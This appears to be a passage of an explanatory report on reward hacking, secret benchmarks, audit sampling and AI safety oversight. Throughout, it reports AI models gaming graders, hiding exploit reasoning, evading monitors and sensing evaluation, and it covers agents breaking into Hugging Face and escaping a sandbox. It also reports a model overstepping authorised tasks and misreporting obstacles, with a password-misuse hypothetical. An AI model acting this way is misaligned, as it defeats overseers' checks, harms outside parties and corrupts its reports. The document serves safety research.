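After these audits, OpenAI called for tests written privately and specifically for AI models, such as GDPval, a benchmark for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers mark the work. For tests that do go online, it recommended passwords and canary strings. A canary string is an unusual piece of text that lets developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. Writing tests privately is expensive, but it prevents the kind of exposure found in SWE-bench for as long as the tasks don't leak.

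One objection to hiding a test is that outsiders cannot find faults in tasks they cannot see. On the forum page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one programmer describes auditing the whole public set and finding 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. The programmer reported this to the maintainers and got no reply. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also counts tests that were too easy to pass, so the two audits broadly support each other. The programmer could do this audit only because the tasks were public. SWE-bench Pro also includes tasks based on private code, which outsiders cannot check in this way.

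Secrecy is also convenient for the test's owner. When a company writes a private benchmark, runs it and publishes its own score, readers have to trust the company on all three steps. Private material can also get into training data by accident, as it did with CursorBench, and readers know about that case only because Cursor disclosed it.

One compromise is to publish the scoring rule and hide the test items. This works well if the only practical way to satisfy the rule is to do the task. For example, knowing that a mathematics answer must match the correct number exactly doesn't help anyone game the test. The compromise is much riskier with an AI judge, because developers can study its published instructions and adapt the model's style to them. In the case Wahi recounts, an automatic search over prompts did almost exactly that, and the judge's pass rate rose although the work had not improved.

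However, publishing the scoring rule would not have exposed SWE-bench's faults, because everyone already knew that all the tests had to pass. The mistakes were in the tests for individual problems. To find such mistakes, someone independent has to read the problems along with their answers and tests.

That does not require publishing everything. Suppose an organiser picks 100 of 731 hidden tasks at random, gives them to outside reviewers, publishes them with the findings, and never uses them again. If 30% of the 731 tasks were broken, the reviewers would usually find between 22 and 38 broken ones. That is precise enough to show that the test is seriously flawed, and 631 tasks would remain hidden. The organiser would have to write replacements, and nobody could correct the other tasks until reviewers had read them too. This still seems better than complete secrecy or complete openness for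 any test used to decide whether to release a model.

### Can a model infer a grader it cannot see?

A model trained on a grader's scores can learn how the grader behaves even if it never sees the grader's code. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, using programming problems and an open model of 14 billion parameters. They left three known weaknesses in the grader that supplied the reward. The model saw the problem descriptions but not the tests, and nobody told it that the grader had weaknesses. The researchers kept a complete grader out of training and used it to measure whether the solutions really worked.

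The pass rate on the weak grader rose to 86%, while on the complete grader it peaked at 49% around training step 100 and then fell to 12%.

At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model a finished solution without any scores and asked whether it was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and why. Two other models rated the replies. From about step 47, the model often recognized what the grader would accept, and from about step 103 it often reasoned about how to exploit the grader. Sustained hacking began only at about step 164, so a developer tracking only the hacking rate would have had no warning for most of that time. Versions that hacked less than 5% of the time but did well on all the questions were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later.

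The model's written reasoning left out nearly a third of the understanding of exploits that the model showed when asked directly.

The researchers also changed the grader partway through. After they repaired two of its three weaknesses, the third accounted for 85–91% of the model's hacks. Switching the reward to the complete grader cut hacking from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's answers to the questions barely changed. When the researchers brought back the weak grader, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Correcting a grader can therefore stop most hacking, but the model can quickly resume it if the weaknesses return.

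The model may not have deduced everything from its scores, because the grader used a common testing tool that the model had very probably met in earlier training. The researchers also planted the weaknesses, which were few, and studied only programming. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ in other domains and with less artificial graders. Still, the experiment is good evidence that hiding a weak grader from a model is not enough when the grader scores every attempt. The complete grader could reveal the decline because the model had never trained on it before the researchers switched the reward.

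### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent that can act on other systems may try to learn directly how a hidden scorer works. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

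The agents believed, from a published paper about the benchmark, that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer as well as whether it was right. METR believes OpenAI had not implemented the check on method. If so, the agents put a great deal of effort into getting round a check that did not exist.

METR words its conclusion about motive cautiously, which the evidence justifies. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to go through. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

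The case shows that hiding a scorer does not keep capable agents from looking for it, and that the search can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. It does not show that OpenAI should have published the scorer. Agents that knew there was no check on their methods could have cheated more simply. That might have spared Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have accepted a false score. No comparison group had a visible scorer, so nobody can say how much the secrecy contributed.

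Other conditions probably mattered more. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks with no legitimate solution, and agents that were supposed to be isolated could communicate with one another. Checking beforehand that every task could be solved would have removed a strong incentive to cheat, whether or not the scorer was hidden. Effective isolation would have protected Hugging Face even if the agents had still tried to cheat.

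## How much human checking is enough

People who read a sample of a model's outputs can catch faults that neither the reward nor a hidden test measures. How many outputs they need to read depends on the purpose. Reading about 300 will usually reveal a fault that affects one reply in a hundred, but finding one as rare as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 takes thousands. Estimating how common a fault is takes more reading than finding it, and removing the incentive to hack during training depends on the penalty as well as the number of checks. In experiments, reviewers often miss faults in the outputs they read, which complicates these calculations.

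### Finding a fault at least once

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction f of outputs, and a reviewer reads n outputs chosen at random. Each output is free of the fault with probability 1 − f, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

When f is small, (1 − f)^n is close to e^(−fn), which falls to about 5% when fn reaches 3, so reading about 3/f outputs gives a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

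| Frequency of the fault | Replies to read for a 95% chance | Time at one minute per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | half an hour |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 35.2 in 100,000 | about 8,500 | 142 hours |
| 1.7 in 100,000 | about 176,000 | 2,900 hours |

The first row helps explain how a few testers could sense that something was off about GPT-4o before its release. A problem with the model's manner that affects one conversation in ten will show up in an afternoon of testing.

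The last two rows give the actual and forecast rates of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. A developer who believed the forecast would have concluded that people had no realistic chance of finding the hack by reading replies. At the actual rate, one person reading full-time after release could probably have found it in under four weeks.

If a reviewer reads n replies and finds no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). A thousand clean replies are therefore compatible with a fault rate of 0.3%. For a service that answers a million messages a day, that would mean 3,000 faulty replies daily.

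The formula assumes that replies are independent. Twenty replies from one long conversation provide less information than twenty from different conversations, because a model that shows a fault once in a conversation may well repeat it. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault. If reviewers recognise it only half the time, they need to read twice as many replies, or about 17,000 for calculator hacking at its real rate.

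### Why OpenAI's threshold is higher

One strange reply among 8,500 may look like an accident. To judge whether GPT-5.4 had any new kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues assumed in their study of simulated deployments that OpenAI's automated audit would notice a new kind if the sample contained at least ten examples of it. They made no assumption about kinds with fewer examples.

They also allowed for as many as ten new kinds, and wanted at most a 5% risk that any sufficiently common one would fall short of ten examples. Dividing the 5% equally leaves a risk of 0.5% for each kind. To have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, a fault has to appear about 20 times on average. The sample contained about 700,000 replies, so the threshold was

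20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.86 per 100,000.

The simple rule of 3/n would give 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample, so the stricter standard raises the threshold almost sevenfold. Most of the increase comes from requiring ten sightings, which alone would put the threshold at about 2.2 per 100,000 for a single kind of fault at a 5% risk.

The weak point is the assumption that the audit detects every fault that appears at least ten times in its sample. If it needed 20 examples to detect a pattern, the threshold would rise to about 4.8 per 100,000. If it couldn't recognise a certain kind of fault, a larger sample wouldn't help. OpenAI could test the assumption by hiding ten examples of a fault that is new to the audit among ordinary replies, and repeating this with many different faults. The test is worth running because OpenAI's monitor for coding agents underrated many serious cases of an unfamiliar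 fault.

Even a perfect audit will probably miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

### Random samples and targeted ones

Reading 700,000 replies at one minute each would take a person nearly 12,000 hours. Developers therefore use an automatic grader on every reply and have people check the grader. Which replies people read then matters as much as how many they read.

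Suppose a grader reads 100,000 replies and flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers read all the flagged replies and find 60 real faults, about one in every 17. Reading flagged replies is an efficient way to find faults, but it gives no information about the 99,000 replies the grader passed. The reviewers then read 2,000 of those at random and find 2 more faults. Each of the 2 represents 49.5 unflagged replies, so the best estimate is that the grader missed 99 faults, compared with the 60 it caught.

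That estimate is very rough, because finding 2 faults in a sample of that size is compatible with anything from about 12 to about 360 missed faults. Still, the reviewers now know that the grader may be missing most of the faults. They could not have learned this by checking only flagged replies, however many they checked.

The calculation works because every reply had a known chance of selection, and each fault found counts as one divided by its reply's chance of selection. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately choosing conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for that choice in the same way. Nobody can apply this correction to user complaints, because the chance that a user complains about a given fault is unknown. The correction also fails if reviewers read only the cases a monitor rates as severe, since all the others then have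 no chance of selection. It is therefore worth having people read even a small random sample of unflagged outputs, although most readers will find nothing.

### Correcting the grader's count

A grader makes two kinds of error, missing some faults and flagging some sound replies. If people label a small set of replies that the grader has also labelled, a developer can estimate both error rates and correct the grader's total. Let r be the true share of faulty replies, s the share of faulty replies that the grader flags, and w the share of sound replies that it flags by mistake. The grader then flags a share

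F = rs + (1 − r)w,

and solving for r gives

r = (F − w) / (s − w).

Suppose the grader flags 5% of 100,000 replies. On a human-labelled set, it flagged 160 of 200 faulty replies, so s is 80%, and 20 of 1,000 sound ones, so w is 2%. The corrected rate is

(0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 3.8%.

So about 3,850 replies are faulty, and the grader's 5,000 flags include roughly 1,900 false alarms, while it missed about 770 real faults.

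The corrected rate can be no more reliable than the labels used to calculate it. With 1,000 sound replies in the labelled set, the false-alarm rate could plausibly lie between 1.1% and 2.9%. That uncertainty alone puts the corrected rate between 2.8% and 4.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the labelled set and the main sample, and notes that published evaluations typically omit such an interval.

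With very few labels, the method can give a negative rate, which is impossible. If people had labelled only 50 sound replies and the grader had happened to flag 3, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 6%. That is more than the share it flagged overall, so the corrected rate would be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which examines whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue, had this problem with films. The labelled set contained only three films from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

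In the same study, the automatic judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These errors partly cancelled out, so the estimated rate was off by only 4 percentage points. A grader can therefore be accurate enough to estimate a rate but too unreliable to reward or punish individual outputs. The judge's error rate also ranged from 2.3% on the film catalogue to 21.8% on Amazon's, so labels from one catalogue would have been a poor basis for correcting results on the other.

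*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction to an AI grader's scores can be biased if the labelled responses differ from the ones under test, and that the paper's own diagnostic checks would not detect the difference. This is a particular problem when a company releases a new model. If the new model has learned in training a style that the grader scores too highly, a correction based on error rates from the old model's replies will leave the new model's score too high. People need to label some of the new model's replies before each release.

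When faults are rare, having people read the replies a grader flags works better than relying on the formula. Suppose a grader catches 90% of calculator hacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of other replies. At the real rate of 35.2 hacks per 100,000 replies, it would flag about 132 replies in every 100,000, and about 100 of those would be false alarms. People would have to label about 100,000 replies to estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, but they could read the 132 flagged replies and remove the false alarms in a couple of hours. They would then need a random sample only to estimate how many hacks the grader missed.

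### When a hack stops paying

A check that changes the reward can also change what a model learns. In this invented example, an honest attempt at a hard task earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise earns 0. A hack always earns 1 unless a reviewer catches it, in which case it scores −L. If reviewers audit a share a of outputs and recognise every hack they read, a hack earns on average

(1 − a) − aL = 1 − a(1 + L).

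Honest work earns 0.4 on average, so hacking stops paying when

a > 0.6 / (1 + L).

If reviewers recognise only half the hacks they read, they have to audit twice as many outputs.

| Score for a caught hack | Audit rate needed if reviewers recognise every hack | Audit rate needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | No rate is enough |
| −1 | 30% | 60% |
| −2 | 20% | 40% |
| −5 | 10% | 20% |
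| −11 | 5% | 10% |

If the only penalty were losing the reward and reviewers missed half the hacks, the required checking rate would be 120%. Hacking would have a higher expected reward than honest work even if reviewers checked every output.

The difficulty of the task matters too. With a penalty of −5 and perfect recognition, an audit rate of 0.8% is enough on a task that the model solves honestly 95% of the time. On one that it solves 5% of the time, the rate has to be about 16%. A uniform audit rate therefore wastes effort on easy tasks and does too little on hard ones, where agents have the most to gain from a shortcut. A developer usually knows roughly how often a model passes each kind of task and could set the audit rate accordingly. (A high pass rate on a supposedly hard task would itself be a reason to look.)

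Raising the penalty instead of the audit rate has two drawbacks. By the formula, a score of −59 would make an audit rate of 1% sufficient, but a short training run might then include only a handful of audits, and whether they caught any hacks would be largely luck. Reviewers also sometimes mistake honest work for hacking, and at −59 a single such mistake would cancel the reward from 59 honest successes.

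The formula applies when the model cannot tell which outputs reviewers will read. Developers can ensure this by choosing the sample after the model has answered. The audit results also have to affect the reward, because a spot-check that only informs the decision to release a model does not lower the expected reward for hacking during training.

### An experiment with audits during training

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers cannot, in general, detect hacks from the training record alone, without audits. The proof compares two possible worlds, one in which every answer the grader accepts is correct and one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The grader gives the same scores in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. No monitor that uses only the record can distinguish the two worlds, however much data it has.

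The proof shows only that a monitor can't find the grader's mistakes by relying on the grader's own verdicts. It doesn't cover monitors that know something about the task. Someone who reads a program and sees five stored answers where there should be a sorting routine knows what sorting requires, and that knowledge rules out the first world.

Moya and colleagues then tested audits in September 2026 on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits according to a rule and write the resulting twelve digits. The grader checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the rest wrong, so the model could earn full reward by copying the hint instead of solving the task. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement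 learning.

| Share of accepted answers audited | Accepted by the grader | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 98.9% | 97.2% |

Judging by the acceptance rate, all four trained versions were nearly perfect. Without audits, almost every accepted answer was a hack.

The method was more complex than a fixed penalty. It used the audited answers to estimate which change to the model's weights would make hacks more likely. It then removed the part of that change that would also affect the acceptance rate, and moved the weights in the opposite direction to what remained. When only a quarter of accepted answers were audited, each hack found counted four times, to account for hacks in the answers that weren't audited. A simpler version without the removal step ended up about as accurate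 but improved more slowly.

These results provide little evidence about human reviewers, because the auditor was a program that knew the right answers and never made a mistake. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate labels can weaken the correction.

The experiment was also very small. Each run produced 320 answers in training. The researchers ran each setting five times and tested each resulting model on 32 prompts, with four answers per prompt. Results varied by 2 to 5 percentage points between runs, so the slightly better result at 25% than at 50% is not meaningful. More importantly, the model copied the hint in 39% of its answers at the start, because the researchers had taught it to. At a 25% audit rate, a run included 72 audits on average, and most of the early ones would have found a hack. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 had been a hack, 72 audits would have had a 7%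 chance of finding even one. A low audit rate is therefore much better at suppressing a hack that is already common than at catching one as it emerges.

### An automatic auditor

If people cannot audit a quarter of all outputs, perhaps a program can. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), first published in February, describes such a system, which has no human reviewers. The auditor is a small classifier that takes as input a reward model's internal activations, the numbers the reward model computes on the way to its score. Those activations can contain information about an answer that is missing from the score.

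The researchers trained the auditor against an opposing language model, whose reward rose when it scored well and escaped detection. They then used the trained auditor during ordinary training to reduce the reward for answers that looked like exploits. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the sycophancy rate was 34.1% before training, 67.6% after training without the auditor, and 36.4% after training with it. Gaming of coding tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, while the pass rate on held-out tests rose slightly. The auditor still missed many coding exploits, and the labels for gaming came from another model, GPT-4.

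The opponent's hacking also spread beyond the task it was trained on. After it was trained on code gaming alone, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, though nothing had rewarded it for agreeing with users. Beigi and colleagues describe this as 22.5% higher, but the rise is 22.5 percentage points, or about 62% of the original rate. The opponent was learning to look for exploits and hide them, so ordinary training might cause less spread. Still, the result is a good reason for reviewers to sample conversations as well as code when only the coding reward has changed. The goblins likewise turned up far from the personality that OpenAI had rewarded for playfulness.

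The auditor's skill did not transfer as readily. An auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, whereas one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. An automatic auditor may therefore do little against hacks unlike those it was trained on, and human checking is most needed for these.

It would also raise many false alarms when hacks are rare. On code, it misclassified about 5% of genuine answers and 5% of exploits. If one answer in a hundred were an exploit, only about 15% of its flags would be right. That may be acceptable when a flag only lowers a reward, but a person would need to check each flag before anyone relied on it as evidence of cheating.

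The auditor learned what a genuine answer looks like mainly from answers people preferred. The researchers validated these examples against other measures, but they acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need a different remedy. If people reliably prefer flattering answers, an auditor trained on their preferences may well treat flattery as genuine.

### How often reviewers are wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes its mistakes harder for people to spot. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could write tests and run the code. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

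After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, although the answers were barely more accurate. The rate at which reviewers accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 points in one version of the reading task and by 18.3 points on programs. The trained models invented supporting evidence or cherry-picked it from the passages. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

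In that version of the reading task, false approvals rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, so reviewers caught 35% of wrong answers instead of 59%. Training against reviewers could therefore make their checks less effective. With a penalty of −5 in the earlier example, the audit rate needed to remove the incentive to hack would rise from about 17% to about 29%.

However, later work casts serious doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the reward model never saw the passage that each question was about, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore learn to sound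 convincing, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the reading experiment with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, yet the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, where the original set-up had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

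Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. Their criticism is about how strong this incentive is when developers train sensibly on paid reviewers' judgements. The original experiment is now weak evidence on that question.

It is still useful evidence about the reviewers. Before any of the disputed training, they misjudged 41–43% of answers in the reading task and 31% of programs, while guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time. The three-minute limit must explain much of this, since few people can read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in that time.

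The replication also showed that the trained models chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Each answer came with its own reasonable-looking argument, so no reviewer would have noticed the fault from a single answer, but anyone who saw twenty in a row would have been suspicious.

### Second opinions, experts and AI assistance

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If each catches 60% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, they catch 84% together. But if 30% of faults are disguised well enough to fool everybody, and the reviewers' mistakes on the rest are unrelated, two reviewers who each catch 60% overall catch only about 69% together.

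Such shared mistakes appear to be common in Wen and colleagues' data. Reviewers' judgements of programs correlated at 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the correlation between reviewers would be only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). They evidently misjudged many of the same programs, so their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks.

Giving reviewers more time may help more than adding reviewers. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers in the reading task, so the questions were within human ability. Suppose a company can pay for 100 hours of review, and one output in a hundred is faulty. At three minutes each, reviewers read 2,000 outputs. If they catch 59% of the faults and wrongly reject 20% of sound outputs, they find about 12 real faults among some 400 false alarms. Rechecking the rejected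 outputs at fifteen minutes each would take about another 100 hours. Spending fifteen minutes on each output from the start would cover only 400 outputs and find at most 4 faults, but with far fewer false alarms. Quick review is therefore suited to finding common faults, while slower review is better for labels that will be used to correct a grader or penalise a model.

Expertise matters most when a fault leaves no visible sign. An experienced programmer may recognise a security hole that a student would miss even with unlimited time. Fatigue could reduce that advantage, because a reviewer who has just read 200 sound replies may stop expecting to find a faulty one. A company can measure both effects by mixing outputs with known faults into the ordinary sample. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted faults in the first hour and 25 of 50 in the fourth, the later checks are considerably less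 reliable. The company could shorten the shifts, or allow for the lower catch rate when it calculates the sample size.

The same method would show whether AI assistance helps. The company could give reviewers an assistant for a random half of the planted faults, then compare how many faults they catch and how many sound outputs they wrongly reject with and without it. Beigi and colleagues found that GPT-4, working from the text alone, gave genuine answers an average score of 0.78 and exploits 0.34. A model can evidently give reviewers useful hints, but they might also defer to it when it is wrong.

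That risk is smaller if the assistant supplies evidence that the reviewer can check. An input that makes a program fail is more useful than an opinion that the program looks doubtful, because the reviewer can run the program on that input. Calculator hacking is even simpler to check, because the reviewer can recognise it in seconds if the assistant shows that the browser tool received a sum and no search terms.

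## What companies and laws require

Developers mostly decide for themselves which tests to keep secret and how many outputs people read. The European Union and California require the largest developers to assess severe risks and disclose some of what they do, but largely let them choose their methods. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its own rules because of how the model behaved in internal tests. The company explained the decision publicly only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or how much better its successor had to be.

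### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages in a model's development. During research, OpenAI trains and runs the model in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally OpenAI releases it to customers. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review of both the model and the safeguards.

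OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the conclusions of these reviews, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions must reach either body. But Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 on terms that let the committee halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

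OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify it.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists several of the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. Developers should look for flaws in their training data, using AI agents and manual review, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking models that do. Automatic graders do not see the model's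 written reasoning, because rewarding or penalising it could teach the model to hide misconduct from the monitors that read it.

OpenAI has not always kept to that last rule. It found that it had accidentally given some graders the reasoning of recent models during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's account of the consequences. An outsider who had read only the guidelines would not have known about the lapse.

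Human review of outputs mostly begins with an alert. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes rules under which classifiers check a model's activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a critical security boundary is at stake, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Since September, OpenAI has also monitored all customer use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools.

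On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alert was prompt, but OpenAI took much longer to stop the run than the rules suggest. Staff may have had a reason to wait, such as initially believing the alert was false, but the article gives none.

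These rules govern what staff do after an alert. As Help Net Security describes them, they do not include a random sample of outputs that raised no alert, so they provide no estimate of how much the monitors miss.

OpenAI has published data and code for some of its tests of monitorability, but other tests in the same collection rely on private or restricted data. OpenAI's own teams could still tune a model to the private tests, so it matters whether the employees who train a model can also see the tests that decide its release.

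Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, mainly for catastrophic risks. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy now relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety work, and no longer includes the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. Once a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before general release.

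A model that flatters its users or invents web searches would normally fall outside both frameworks, because neither fault is catastrophic in itself. OpenAI went further in May 2025, when it promised to let problems such as deception and personality flaws block a launch.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and use it in ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that, in tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on telling users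 about its work.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it would also try to use outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence and restraint.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program but lacks permission to read the database it needs. If it stops and asks, the task stays unfinished. If it finds a colleague's password and uses it, the program works. A grader that checks only the program rewards the agent for using the password, and a report that leaves out the password will probably please a user who never looks further. A reward for persistence could therefore produce both of the faults that OpenAI found. This is only a possible explanation. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause but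 has not published a finding, so it is too early to call those faults reward hacking.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main alignment results from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day. The public information on the three versions comes to this:

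| Model | Staying within its task | Reporting its work | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Used as the baseline for GPT-6.2 | Used as the baseline for GPT-6.2 | Released in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Below OpenAI's standard | Below OpenAI's standard, and more deceptive than its predecessor | Held back |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 on most alignment tests, especially of work as an agent | More likely than GPT-6 to omit known obstacles | Released in November |

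Poor reporting was one of the two faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, yet GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one part of reporting. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse still, which would make GPT-6.2 a large improvement on it. Or OpenAI may have accepted in November a level of reporting close to the one it had rejected in September. Outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI published all three models' scores on the same tests, the threshold for release, and the date it set that threshold.

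OpenAI also changed which tests it published around this time. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tests of honesty towards users covered deception in coding and a broken search tool. A test called "Blocker Deception" appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, nine days after the decision on GPT-6.1, and again in the GPT-6.2 card. Judging by its name, the test measures whether a model admits to an obstacle it ran into. If so, OpenAI began to publish a test of the kind of fault that had just stopped a release, which is an improvement. Nothing published shows whether the test played any part in the decision on GPT-6.1.

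OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Terra. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, came out on 26 October, before GPT-6.1 Astra was released.

thezvi doubts that similar scores mean similar behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, a test result of 1% implies a rate of 2% in unsuspected use when it recognises half the cases, and 4% when it recognises three-quarters. Nobody has published figures that would allow this calculation for the two Astra models, so it is going too far to conclude, as thezvi does, that equal scores indicate lost ground. But they are not good evidence of equal safety either.

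The decision largely fulfills OpenAI's promise of May 2025. The day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a more capable model because of how the model behaved. But the promise also covered a harder case, when people have doubts but the measurements look good, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's own tests had found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision is little evidence of what the company would do if only a few testers objected.

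### What the law requires

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this category. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. Developers must also reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

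Article 55 does not require an outside evaluator, and it does not mention hidden tests or people reading a sample of outputs. A developer could comply with its wording using tests that its own staff wrote, ran and marked.

The Act sets more specific duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but an amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A general chatbot or coding assistant is not high-risk just because many people use it. Developers of high-risk systems will have to test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the standard after seeing the results. They will also have to collect and analyse data on performance after sale. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. A company could provide this supervision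 without checking a random sample of outputs to estimate an error rate.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds detail to some of what Article 55 leaves open. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they search for an evaluator and find none. After release, they give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and to its written reasoning. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' test inputs or outputs without permission. This last rule protects hidden measures, although the code is meant to control systemic risks rather than to prevent reward hacking in general. The code does not set an audit rate.

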